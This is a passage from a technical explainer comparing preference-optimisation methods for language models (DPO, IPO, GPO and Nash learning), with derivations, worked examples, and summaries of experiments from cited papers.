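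Unanimous preferences are common when few raters judge each pair. If 80% of raters prefer y, three randomly chosen raters will all pick it 51% of the time, and five will do so 33% of the time. In those cases, DPO treats the true 80% preference as 100%. Many preference datasets have only one verdict per pair, which is always unanimous.

DPO can push the probability of some responses towards zero even when no single response wins every comparison. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, identify when this happens using a condition that Ford proved in 1957. The condition concerns a graph with an arrow from each response to every response it has beaten at least once. If every response can be reached from every other by following arrows, DPO has an optimum that gives them all positive probability.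 Otherwise, provided raters have compared every pair, some group of responses has never lost to any response outside it, and DPO's loss keeps falling as the policy moves all its probability into that group.

In CoVal, an OpenAI dataset of human preferences in which several people judged the same responses, 1,320 of 1,399 sets of judgments (about 94%) meet the condition. A prompt with only one recorded comparison always fails it, because there is one arrow and no path back.

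These results describe where DPO's loss pushes the policy, but training may stop long before the policy gets there. A language model also shares its parameters across prompts, so it can't fit every pair separately. Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can help, but want an objective that doesn't rely on it.

In theory, RLHF has the same optimum as DPO, so it should have the same problem. Azar and colleagues suggest that it avoids this because its reward model is underfitted. Fitting unanimous comparisons perfectly would require infinite scores, but developers regularise the reward model, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

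The explanation is plausible, but the paper has no experiment that tests it. Finite scores also don't guarantee a moderate policy, since with τ = 0.1, a score gap of 3 multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(30), or about ten trillion. The limited number of reinforcement learning steps probably also keeps the policy from becoming too extreme.

### From win rates to a squared loss

A bounded Ψ removes the infinity. The simplest choice is the identity, Ψ(q) = q, which gives IPO its name. Write w(y) for the average win rate of y against responses from μ. The objective becomes

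E[w(y)] − τ KL(π, π_ref),

where the average is over responses y from the policy. As *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, this is the ordinary RLHF objective with a win rate as the reward. The closed form for RLHF therefore applies:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/τ) / Z.

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the optimal policy can't change the odds between two responses by more than a factor of exp(1/τ), however one-sided the preferences are.

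A developer could estimate w with a reward model and then use reinforcement learning. Azar and colleagues instead derived a loss that needs neither. They begin as DPO does, by comparing two responses so that Z cancels. For any y and y', let

ρ(y, y') = log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − log(π(y') / π_ref(y')).

This is the log-ratio gap from before, now for any two responses. The optimal policy satisfies

ρ(y, y') = (w(y) − w(y')) / τ

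for every pair. To solve all these equations at once, they minimise the average squared error,

L(π) = E[(ρ(y, y') − (w(y) − w(y')) / τ)²],

where y and y' come independently from μ. The optimal policy makes every term zero. It is also the only minimum, provided that μ and the reference policy can produce the same responses. If μ never produces some response, the loss places no constraint on its probability.

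The win rates are still unknown, and estimating even one would take many comparisons. The next step replaces the difference w(y) − w(y') with a single recorded choice, I(y, y'), which is 1 if the rater chose y and 0 otherwise. The two need not match for a given pair, even on average. In the running example, w(B) − w(A) is 0.10, but raters choose B over A 45% of the time, so I(B, A) averages 0.45.

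The substitution works because the errors cancel across pairs. If a(y) = log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), then ρ(y, y') = a(y) − a(y'). When we expand the square, the ρ² term is the same in both versions and the squared target doesn't depend on the policy, so we only need to compare the product of ρ and the target.

With recorded choices, the average product is E[(a(y) − a(y')) I(y, y')]. For a fixed y, I averages to w(y) over its opponents. For a fixed y', it averages to 1 − w(y'), the rate at which y' loses. Since y and y' have the same distribution, the total is

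E[a(y) w(y)] − E[a(y)(1 − w(y))] = E[a(y)(2w(y) − 1)].

With win rates, the average product is

E[(a(y) − a(y'))(w(y) − w(y'))] = 2E[a(y) w(y)] − 2E[a(y)] E[w(y)].

Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average of w is one half, and the two expressions are equal. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant, and one preference label per pair is enough.

Each recorded comparison can appear in the loss twice, once with the winner first (I = 1) and once with the loser first (I = 0). Writing ρ for the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, the average of the two terms is

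½[(ρ − 1/τ)² + ρ²] = (ρ − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The last term is constant. **IPO therefore minimises the average of (ρ − 1/(2τ))² over the recorded comparisons.**

The target for the gap ρ is 0.5 when τ = 1 and 5 when τ = 0.1. IPO's loss rises once the gap passes this target, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, though by smaller and smaller amounts.

### Worked cases

Suppose there are only two responses, y₁ always beats y₂, and both the reference policy and μ are uniform. The average win rates of y₁ and y₂ are 0.75 and 0.25, because each response is compared with itself half the time, with a win rate of 0.5. IPO gives y₁ a probability of σ(0.5/τ), which is close to one half when τ is large and approaches 1 as τ falls to zero.

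If raters prefer y₁ 80% of the time, IPO gives y₁ a probability of σ(0.3/τ). DPO gives it σ(1.39/τ), because the log-odds of 80% are 1.39. The table shows the probability of y₁ under each method, both when the method is given the true preference and when it is given a small sample in which y₁ won every time.

| τ | IPO, true 80% | IPO, sample 100% | DPO, true 80% | DPO, sample 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
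| 10 | 50.7% | 51.2% | 53.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 57% | 62% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 99.3% | 99.9999% | 100% |

The misleading sample hardly changes IPO's result. DPO's error is largest when τ is large. At τ = 0.1, a common setting in practice, DPO gives y₁ a probability close to 1 even with the true preference, so overfitting can add little error. IPO also makes smaller changes than DPO at the same τ, so a fair comparison has to tune τ separately for each method.

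In the 55-55-95 example, with τ = 0.1 and a uniform μ and reference policy, the weights exp(w/τ) give B a probability of 71%, A 26% and C 4%. B is 2.7 times as likely as A, compared with more than 80 times under the BTL fit. IPO still makes B more likely than A, even though 55% of raters prefer A to B.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for setting the same target gap for every pair, which is too high when the responses are nearly equal and too low when one is much better. IPO does set the same target for each recorded comparison, but when there are many verdicts on the same two responses, opposite verdicts partly cancel and the gap settles at (2p − 1)/(2τ), where p is the share that favour the first. At τ = 0.1, the gap is 0.5 for a 55% preference and 4.5 for a 95% one. With only one verdict per pair, IPO can distinguish close contests from clear ones only through what it learns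 from other comparisons.

The target is also a change relative to the reference policy. At τ = 0.1, it raises the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by a factor of about 148. If the reference policy made the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, the rejected response remains more likely even at zero loss, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows. This happens because IPO compromises with the reference policy, and a small enough τ would reverse the order.

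*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) identifies a more awkward consequence. The loss controls the ratio of the two responses' probabilities but not the probability of either. Halving both probabilities leaves ρ unchanged, and the lost probability can go to responses that no rater has seen. This cannot happen at the exact optimum when μ covers every response the policy can produce, but a finite dataset covers very few of them.

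### Experiments with three and four responses

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on *bandit* problems, in which a policy chooses among fixed options without a prompt. They used three options, a uniform reference policy and very small datasets. They trained each policy for 18,000 steps, with batches of nine comparisons, and repeated every run with 10 random seeds.

The first dataset had one comparison for each pair: y_a beat y_b and y_c, and y_b beat y_c. DPO gave all its probability to y_a at every τ tested, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large. The exact IPO solution gives y_a, y_b and y_c probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% at τ = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% at τ = 0.1. In IPO, τ therefore controls how greedy the policy is, and a small τ makes it nearly greedy.

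The second experiment concerned an option, y_c, that never wins. Such options are common in large datasets, where many responses appear only once and lose. The paper reports that DPO drove the probability of y_c to zero at every τ, while IPO lowered it gradually as τ fell. But the data it lists consist of two comparisons, one in which y_a beat y_b and one in which y_b beat y_a. Neither method's loss then contains y_c, so the score of y_c receives no gradient, and the exact solution for both methods is to stay at the reference policy.

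The listing probably omits a comparison that y_c lost. If y_b also beat y_c once, DPO would reduce the probability of y_c to zero, as reported, and IPO would give it a probability of 23% at τ = 1 and 0.3% at τ = 0.1. The claim about options that never win is sound, even though the printed data cannot produce the reported result.

A third experiment used four options with these preferences:

| | against y₁ | against y₂ | against y₃ | against y₄ | Average win rate |
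|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 50% | 99% | 25% | 25% | 49.75% |
| y₂ | 1% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 37.75% |
| y₃ | 75% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 43.75% |
| y₄ | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 68.75% |

The first three options form a cycle, and y₄ beats all of them. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 IPO chose y₄ and DPO chose y₁. They attribute DPO's choice to the 99% win of y₁ over y₂. But if all pairs come up equally often, DPO's exact solution also favours y₄. The BTL fit gives y₄ the highest score, 0.85 above y₁, so DPO's optimal policy at τ = 0.1 produces y₄ about 5,000 times as often as y₁.

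For y₁ to come first, y₂ would have to make up more than half of the draws from μ. An uneven sample or incomplete training might explain the reported result. The example does show a difference in concentration, since IPO's exact solution gives y₄ only 78%.

### The ranking is still that of a BTL fit

Whenever pairs are drawn independently, a BTL fit ranks responses by average win rate, and IPO uses the win rates themselves as its scores. DPO and IPO therefore raise the same response most relative to the reference policy, in this case y₄, but they differ in how far they separate it from the rest.

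Holliday and colleagues describe the result in terms of voting. When every pair is equally common, IPO is a "proportional Borda" rule, which multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its Borda score, scaled by τ and the numbers of responses and voters. They checked their proofs by computer, using Lean.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) credits IPO with "modeling non-transitive preferences". IPO is well defined for such preferences, but it reduces each response to one number, so its policy can't represent which response beats which. In the two-thirds cycle, the average win rates are equal under a uniform μ, so IPO leaves the reference policy unchanged. If μ instead produces A half the time and B and C a quarter each, C comes first with 54% at τ = 0.1, because it beats A, the most common opponent.

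The policy IPO learns depends on μ even when the BTL assumption holds. Suppose A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. DPO recovers these scores whatever μ is. IPO uses the difference in average win rate between A and B, which is 0.204 under a uniform μ and 0.223 if μ draws C only 10% of the time and splits the rest equally. At τ = 0.1, these differences make A 7.7 and 9.3 times as likely as B, respectively. This dependence is a drawback of dropping the assumption, though a modest one here because the order does not change.

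Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove when the order is safe. If preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, as BTL preferences do, IPO ranks the responses correctly under every μ. Without it there is no such guarantee:

- For any fixed μ, there are preferences with a Condorcet winner that IPO fails to put first.
- For any number of responses above two, some transitive preferences let a change of μ move the best response to any position except last.
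- For some transitive preferences, no μ that covers all the responses gives the right order.

IPO's ranking is thus guaranteed only for preferences that already fit a single scale, at least for the purpose of ranking. A developer who adopts IPO because preferences don't fit a score gets a bounded policy, but its ranking depends on where the compared responses came from.

Chen and colleagues show that whenever a Condorcet winner exists, some μ makes IPO rank it first, and that μ can do this simply by producing better responses more often. In the running example, if μ draws A and B 45% of the time each and C 10%, IPO at τ = 0.1 gives A a probability of 49%, B 47% and C 4%. But choosing μ this way requires some knowledge of which responses are good. One later approach draws the opponents from the policy as it trains, which turns IPO into a form of self-play.

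All of this, including the step from win rates to recorded choices, assumes independent pairs. Suppose the data contain A against C and B against C equally often but never A against B. IPO sets the gap between A and C to 0.05/τ and the gap between B and C to 0.45/τ, so B leads A by 0.4/τ. The true difference in average win rate would give a lead of 0.1/τ. At τ = 0.1, B becomes 55 times as likely as A instead of 2.7 times. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes that the agreement with BTL rankings can also fail when some pairs are compared more often than others.

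### Results on language models

The original paper left tests on language models to later work. An early test, *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), compared IPO with DPO on a reasoning puzzle. Changing the strength of the penalty affected IPO's accuracy less than DPO's, as the theory suggests, but neither method helped the model generalise to new kinds of puzzle.

The most careful comparison comes from Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tuned eight methods separately, trying at least six values of the strength parameter for each and several learning rates for nearly all. For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4o judged each model's output against reference summaries. For mathematics, they needed no judge and averaged the success rate over six benchmarks and four random seeds.

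In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, on about 209,000 comparisons. They ran each method three times and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. They took most of IPO's settings from earlier work and did not tune them for this model.

| Test | Before preference training | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
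| Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | 35.6% | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 7B (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | 22.2% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 14B (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | 24.0% | 32.8% | 32.3% |
| 11 benchmarks, OLMo 3 7B (Dutulescu and colleagues) | 39.9% | 41.0% | 40.7% |

The differences between DPO and IPO are small in every row. IPO did best of the eight methods in one of Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests, the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral 7B. Other comparisons are just as mixed. In *ConfPO* (2025), IPO beat ORPO, which uses no reference policy, in two of four settings on AlpacaEval 2 and lost in the other two.

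The best values of τ help explain why IPO's limit made so little difference. Across the six tasks on which Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned the methods, the best τ for IPO was between 0.001 and 0.05, 2 to 10 times smaller than the best value for DPO. These values of τ set the target gap between 10 and 500. The gap is summed over the tokens in a response, so 500 is not absurd for long answers, but it is a very loose limit.

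At τ = 0.001, IPO pushes a pair with a gap of 50 only 10% less strongly than a pair with a gap of zero. Unless the gaps grow into the hundreds, the target has almost no effect, and the length of training limits the policy instead. Gorbatovski and colleagues made only one pass through the data, as did Dutulescu and colleagues. DPO's runaway gaps should appear most clearly in much longer training, as in the bandit experiments, so these results provide little evidence about whether IPO would prevent them.

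DPO can fail when its penalty is weak. Dutulescu and colleagues found that its average score peaked at around τ = 0.02 and fell sharply at lower values. At τ = 0.002, the model had lost almost all its ability. They did not run IPO at those values. They suspect that DPO suppresses useful words that appear in rejected responses, which differs from Azar and colleagues' explanation. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO result on Llama 3.1 8B at τ = 0.003, with a learning rate ten times lower, so the risk of failure depends on how far training moves the model as well as on τ.

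IPO is easy to try because it is a one-line option in TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for noisy preference data, for training over several epochs, and when DPO's training loss approaches zero while its test results get worse. This advice is sensible given the theory, but the guide offers no experiment to support it, and the comparisons above did not test those conditions.

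## GPO: changing the loss function on offline comparisons

DPO and IPO both learn from a recorded comparison through one number, the log-ratio gap ρ, but they apply different functions to it. Generalised preference optimisation (GPO) does not fix that function, so Tang and colleagues could compare six functions under the same conditions. They found that the choice of function mattered less than the strength τ.

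### Preference fitting as classification

The idea comes from binary classification, the task of assigning each example one of two labels. Here an example is a pair of responses, and the label records which one the rater chose. A reward model predicts the label from the difference between the scores it gives the two responses. The sign of the difference determines the predicted label, and its size indicates how confident the prediction is.

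The obvious loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, but it is flat except for a single jump, so its gradient can't guide training. Statisticians therefore use a smoother function f that is high for confident mistakes and falls as the prediction improves. The loss for a reward model r is then the average of f(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the other. Using the logistic loss for f gives the usual BTL fit, but decades of research on classification have produced many alternatives.

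DPO's change of variables works for all of them, because the closed form for the optimal policy holds for any set of scores. Replacing the score difference with τρ gives the GPO loss:

L(π) = E[f(τρ)], where the average is over recorded comparisons.

Tang and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest loss is also the optimal KL-penalised policy for whichever scores minimise f. They considered these functions, with z = τρ:

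| Loss | f(z) | Existing preference method |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−z)) | DPO |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | IPO |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | SLiC |
| Exponential | exp(−z) | None |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | None |
| Savage | 1 / (1 + exp(z))² | None |

Each function slopes downwards at zero, so training starts by widening the gap in favour of the preferred response. The Savage loss is not convex, although the paper describes the whole family as convex. Its curve is concave below z = −0.69 and levels off at 1 as z decreases.

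Two entries differ from the methods they are named after. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) originally applied the hinge to the two responses' raw log-probabilities, without a reference policy, and added a term for imitating the preferred response (*AMaPO*, 2025). The squared loss in the IPO entry reaches zero at ρ = 1/τ, whereas the original loss from Azar and colleagues reaches zero at 1/(2τ), so a strength of 1 in the GPO experiments sets the same target as 0.5 in the original formula.

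### What stops the gap from growing

The GPO loss has no separate penalty for leaving the reference policy. To find where the restraint comes from, Tang and colleagues expand the loss around the start of training, where ρ = 0 for every pair:

E[f(τρ)] ≈ f(0) + f'(0) τ E[ρ] + ½ f''(0) τ² E[ρ²].

Since f'(0) is negative, the second term rewards a wider gap. The last term penalises gaps in either direction, which keeps the policy near the reference policy. This formula is exact for the squared loss. Any other loss with positive curvature at zero initially behaves like a squared loss with regularisation strength τ |f''(0) / f'(0)|. The ratio is 1 for the exponential and truncated quadratic losses and ½ for the logistic and Savage losses, so DPO, which uses the logistic loss, needs twice the τ to start with the same regularisation as the first two. The hinge loss is linear around zero, so it provides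 no regularisation there.

The approximation soon becomes inaccurate. For a pair with a single verdict, the expanded logistic loss has its minimum at τρ = 2, but the real loss keeps falling as τρ increases. After the first steps, the result depends on the tail of f, which is its shape at large gaps. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep falling, although the slope shrinks towards zero. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses become flat at τρ = 1, and the squared loss rises beyond that point.

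The next table shows the value of τρ that minimises each loss for one pair considered alone. This value depends on the share of verdicts that favour the first response.

| Loss | 55% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.20 | 2.94 | No limit |
| Savage | 0.20 | 2.94 | No limit |
| Exponential | 0.10 | 1.47 | No limit |
| Squared | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | 0.10 | 0.90 | Any value from 1 |
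| Hinge | 1 | 1 | Any value from 1 |

The hinge loss limits the gap between two responses, but it separates them just as far for a 55% preference as for a 95% one. The truncated quadratic behaves like IPO when raters are divided, but it doesn't shrink a gap that has passed the target.

Tang and colleagues repeated Azar and colleagues' test with three options, in which the same option always won. At τ = 1, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses still produced a policy that chose only that option, while the other three losses kept the policy closer to the reference policy. Tang and colleagues expect the difference to matter less in practice, because real preferences are almost never unanimous. However, many datasets record only one verdict per pair, which makes every recorded preference unanimous.

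### A penalty on recorded responses

Even where the loss restrains the policy, it does so differently from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. The KL penalty averages over responses sampled from the current policy, while E[ρ²] averages over recorded pairs drawn from μ.

The two would agree if the pairs came from the policy itself. Tang and colleagues show that in that case the gradient of the KL divergence is proportional to the gradient of E[ρ²], with the sampled pairs held fixed. (Their formula is off by a factor of 2, which doesn't affect the argument.) But with recorded data, probability can move to responses outside the dataset without changing the penalty, just as it can under IPO's loss.

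Suppose the reference policy produces A, B and C a third of the time each, and the data compare only A with B. A policy that produces them 5%, 5% and 90% of the time still makes A and B equally likely, so ρ = 0 on every recorded pair and the penalty on those pairs is zero. But its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.70, out of a maximum of 1.10.

The paper's own counterexample uses continuous distributions. The reference policy is a mixture of three Gaussians, centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, and the trained policy is the same mixture shifted by c. The recorded samples come from three narrower Gaussians at randomly chosen positions. Both penalties are zero when c = 0, but the recorded penalty also has local minima at other values of c, some far from 0, where the log-ratios happen to be similar in the regions the samples cover. Gradient descent on this penalty can get stuck at one of these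 minima and leave the KL divergence high.

Training starts at the reference policy, where both penalties are zero, so this problem arises only after the preference term has moved the policy some distance away. Tang and colleagues tracked both penalties while training 700-million-parameter models to summarise text. When τ was large, the two rose together. When τ was small, the recorded penalty grew quickly and tracked the KL divergence poorly.

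They also report that the KL divergence varied by an order of magnitude more than the recorded penalty, even where the two moved together. The ranges they give don't support this in relative terms, since the KL divergence ran from about 0.3 to 30 and the recorded penalty from about 0.03 to 3, a factor of about 100 for each. The KL divergence varied slightly more with the logistic loss than with the other losses.

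### The summarisation experiments

To compare the losses, Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human comparisons of summaries and treated its preferences as the truth. They used it to relabel the whole dataset, then trained much smaller policies on the new labels for 20,000 steps, with each of the six losses and a range of values for τ. Every 2,000 steps, they used the preference model to compare the policy's summaries with those of a fixed policy that had been trained with direct access to the preference model.

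For every loss, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence from the starting model and then fell. RLHF shows the same pattern when a policy starts to exploit errors in its reward model. Here there was no reward model, and the judge that measured the win rate had also labelled the training pairs. The decline must therefore come from what the policy learned from a finite set of pairs, or from how training on those pairs affected other responses.

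All six losses peaked at a similar win rate and a similar KL divergence. The exponential loss was slightly ahead, but Tang and colleagues doubt that the difference is significant. The best strength, however, was near 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and near 10 for the others. At high τ, the squared and truncated quadratic losses kept the policy closest to its starting point, followed by the hinge loss. At low τ, the choice of loss made little difference to the KL divergence.

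The expansion around ρ = 0 explains only part of this. It predicts that the logistic loss needs twice the strength of the squared loss, not ten times, and that the exponential loss needs no more than the squared loss. For the exponential loss, the tails are a better explanation, because it keeps widening the gap long after the squared loss has stopped. The optima are also approximate, and in a separate breakdown of the logistic results, the best overall strength is about 1.

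In a second experiment, the policies learned from the original human labels. PaLM 2, a Google language model, compared 2,000 of each policy's summaries with the starting model's. The peaks were again similar, and direct comparisons between policies trained at τ = 0.1 were roughly even. Nearly all the losses now did best with τ between 0.1 and 1, so the tenfold difference in the best strength appeared only in the first experiment.

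### One score per response

GPO drops the BTL formula but still gives each response one score, so the triangle condition still limits what it can represent. Wills and colleagues point out that their test for score differences does not depend on the training objective. Changing f only changes which preferences fit perfectly. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the squared loss gives a perfect fit only if A beats C 90% of the time, compared with 84% for the logistic loss.

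A general theorem about classification guarantees that if f is convex and smooth and slopes downwards at zero, the best possible predictor gets the direction of every majority right, but only when the predictor is free to treat each pair separately. In the 55-55-95 example, with all pairs equally common, minimising the logistic, squared or exponential loss gives B a higher score than A, although 55% of raters prefer A. The hinge loss gives A and B the same score, 1 above C. So not every loss in the family ranks by average win rate, as DPO and IPO do.

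Tang and colleagues acknowledge that GPO still has theoretical problems when preferences are complex, and they suggest a Nash equilibrium as a possible solution.

Later theory has widened the choice of curves further without removing the single scale. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Unchained*, replace the BTL formula with

p(y ≻ y') = F(u(y) − u(y')),

where F can be any suitable increasing function and raters may also decline to choose. They prove that any loss that strictly decreases as the gap grows is compatible with any such model of choice, whether or not the loss is convex. This admits the Savage loss but excludes IPO's squared loss, which rises after its target. Each response still has a single utility, u(y).

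### Have the losses remained nearly equal?

In *BPO*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the GPO losses and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared 20 methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five runs per method.

| Loss | Sun and colleagues, ordinary gap | Sun and colleagues, balanced margin | Li |
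|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 41.0% | 44.5% | 49.8% |
| Hinge | 41.7% | 46.7% | 49.9% |
| Squared (IPO) | 43.1% | 43.9% | 52.4% |
| Exponential | 43.5% | 43.9% | Not listed |
| Truncated quadratic | 42.4% | 44.3% | Not listed |

With the ordinary gap, the spread is 2.5 points in Sun and colleagues' test and 2.6 in Li's. Li found no method significantly better than DPO, but the test could easily have missed a real difference, since even a 4.1-point lead for ORPO was not significant after the correction for 19 comparisons. Li also used each method's published default settings instead of tuning them. With a 7-billion-parameter model the order reversed, and DPO scored 83.9% to IPO's 81.4%. These results rule out a large, consistent advantage for either loss, but not a difference of a few points on a particular task.

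*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) found similar results when it compared DPO with several variants, including IPO, on writing product reviews in a user's style. No variant was consistently better than DPO, and some did noticeably worse.

The "balanced margin" in the table replaces the gap inside f with the smaller of two quantities: how far the policy has raised the likelihood of the preferred response and, after scaling, how far it has lowered that of the rejected one. An ordinary GPO loss can fall while both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. The balanced margin prevents this. It added 5.0 points with the hinge loss and 3.5 with the logistic loss, but less than 1 with the squared and exponential losses.

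The evidence for those gains is limited. In the paper's main comparison, the new method averaged 46.7% across five benchmarks and DPO averaged 41.0%. Most of that difference comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The new method solved nine of them and DPO solved two. On the other four benchmarks, the new method's average lead is just over 1 point.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found a clearer divide between pairwise and pointwise methods. Pairwise methods, which include DPO, IPO and the rest of GPO, use the difference between two responses' scores. Pointwise methods raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected one's separately. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the four pairwise methods won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, and the four pointwise methods won 13.5% to 17.3%. The gap largely disappeared on easy summarisation and with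 a smaller model. GPO methods are all pairwise and differ only in their loss, which helps explain why they perform so similarly.

Comparisons at a single τ are hard to interpret because the best τ also depends on the learning rate. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) reports two DPO runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the second with double the τ and half the learning rate. Their loss curves were almost identical, but their KL divergences from the reference policy differed substantially, so similar loss curves do not show that two policies have moved equally far from the reference.

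### When the labels are wrong

The choice of loss matters more when many recorded verdicts are wrong. Suppose the policy strongly favours the better response, but someone recorded the verdict the wrong way round, so that τρ = −5. The slope of f determines how strongly this error affects the policy. Its size is about 148 for the exponential loss, 12 for the squared loss, 1 for the logistic loss and 0.01 for the Savage loss. The error has little effect under the Savage loss because that loss is not convex and its curve is nearly flat at large negative gaps.

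Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, build on GPO with *symmetric* losses, for which f(z) + f(−z) is a constant K. If a fraction ε of verdicts is reversed at random, the expected loss becomes

(1 − ε) f(z) + ε f(−z) = (1 − 2ε) f(z) + εK.

If fewer than half the verdicts are reversed, the noise only rescales a symmetric loss and adds a constant, so the best policy doesn't change. One such loss is the sigmoid loss, 1 / (1 + exp(z)), which is the square root of the Savage loss.

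They tested it on Llama 3.2 3B with 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, reversing up to 40% of the verdicts. GPT-4o-mini judged the resulting answers against reference responses. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, DPO's win rate fell from 60.3% with the original labels to 55.5% with 40% reversed, while the sigmoid loss's win rate fell from 63.3% to 60.7%. The sigmoid loss's lead grew from 3.0 to 5.2 points, and on the other dataset it grew from 1.3 to 2.5. All methods used τ = 0.1, so the sigmoid loss may lead on the original labels only because that value suited it better. The growth of its lead is better evidence of robustness.

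The sigmoid loss, however, puts no limit on the gap. Even if only 51% of raters prefer one response, the loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap grows, just as it would if the preference were unanimous. Training therefore captures which response most raters prefer, but not by how much. A developer who chooses this loss to resist bad labels gives up the protection that IPO was designed to provide, and must rely on the small slope at large gaps and on early stopping.

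*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) keeps the logistic loss but treats the preference as uncertain. The method starts from an estimate of the share of raters who prefer each response, then trains on the least favourable value within a set distance of that estimate. If the estimate is 70% and the policy already leans towards the preferred response, the method might use 61% instead, which weakens the push to widen the gap between the two responses. The adjustment is largest when raters are divided and vanishes when they are unanimous. With one recorded judgement per pair, every estimate is 0% or 100%, and the method reduces to ordinary DPO.

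## The Nash equilibrium of a preference model

With evenly sampled data, DPO and IPO both rank B first in the 55-55-95 example, although most raters prefer A. Nash learning instead trains toward a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

### A game between two policies

Two policies receive the same prompt, each produces a response, and a randomly drawn rater picks the better one. The payoff of a policy π against a rival π' is its chance of being picked,

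p(π ≻ π') = Σ π(y) π'(y') p(y ≻ y'),

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. The rival's payoff is 1 − p(π ≻ π'), so one side gains only what the other loses. Two-player games of this sort are the most common way to formalise alignment in game theory, according to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026).

Munos and colleagues look for the policy with the best payoff against its strongest rival:

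max over π of min over π' of p(π ≻ π').

Neither player can guarantee more than 1/2 in this game. Preferences are antisymmetric, meaning that p(y ≻ y') = 1 − p(y' ≻ y), so a policy scores exactly 1/2 against a copy of itself, and a rival can always copy. If the rival had to commit first, the other player could copy the rival's policy and secure at least 1/2. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that when both players may randomise, the order of commitment doesn't change the payoff a player can guarantee. Some policy π* therefore guarantees exactly 1/2. If both players use π*, neither can gain by switching alone, so this is a *Nash equilibrium*.

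The proof assumes only antisymmetry, so it needs neither scores nor transitivity. A trained preference model can violate antisymmetry, for instance by favouring whichever response it reads first, but averaging its output over both orders restores it. The policy must still be allowed to randomise. In the two-thirds cycle, every response loses to another two thirds of the time, and only a mixture wins at least half the time against every response.

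### From elections to search engines

Germain Kreweras proposed this solution in 1965 as a way to combine votes. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, turned it into a full procedure. The ballots determine a lottery over the candidates that is "socially as preferred as every other lottery", and a random draw picks the winner. Social choice theorists now call this lottery a *maximal lottery*. The procedure never elects a candidate whom all voters rank below some other candidate.

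Computer scientists reached the same idea through search engines, which can mix the results of two rankings and observe which ones users choose. Earlier algorithms for learning from such comparisons usually assumed that one option beats all the others. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues replaced that option with a randomised policy that beats or ties every other policy, and named it the *von Neumann winner*. Swamy and colleagues call it the *minimax winner*.

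Dudík and colleagues also point out that duplicates don't affect the equilibrium but can change which option has the highest average win rate. In the 55-55-95 example, replacing B with eight reworded copies would give A the highest average, because each copy would mostly be compared with other copies and win only half the time. The equilibrium is A in both cases. This matters for language models, which can word the same answer in many ways.

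*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) proves that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets two consistency requirements. The first is that if two separate populations would each accept the same lottery, the merged population must accept it too. The second, composition-consistency, is a stronger version of the requirement about duplicates. No rule without randomness can satisfy both.

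### One winner or a mixture

When there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium always produces it. A policy that sometimes produced anything else would lose to the Condorcet winner more than half the time. In the 55-55-95 example, the equilibrium therefore always produces A, however badly C does against B.

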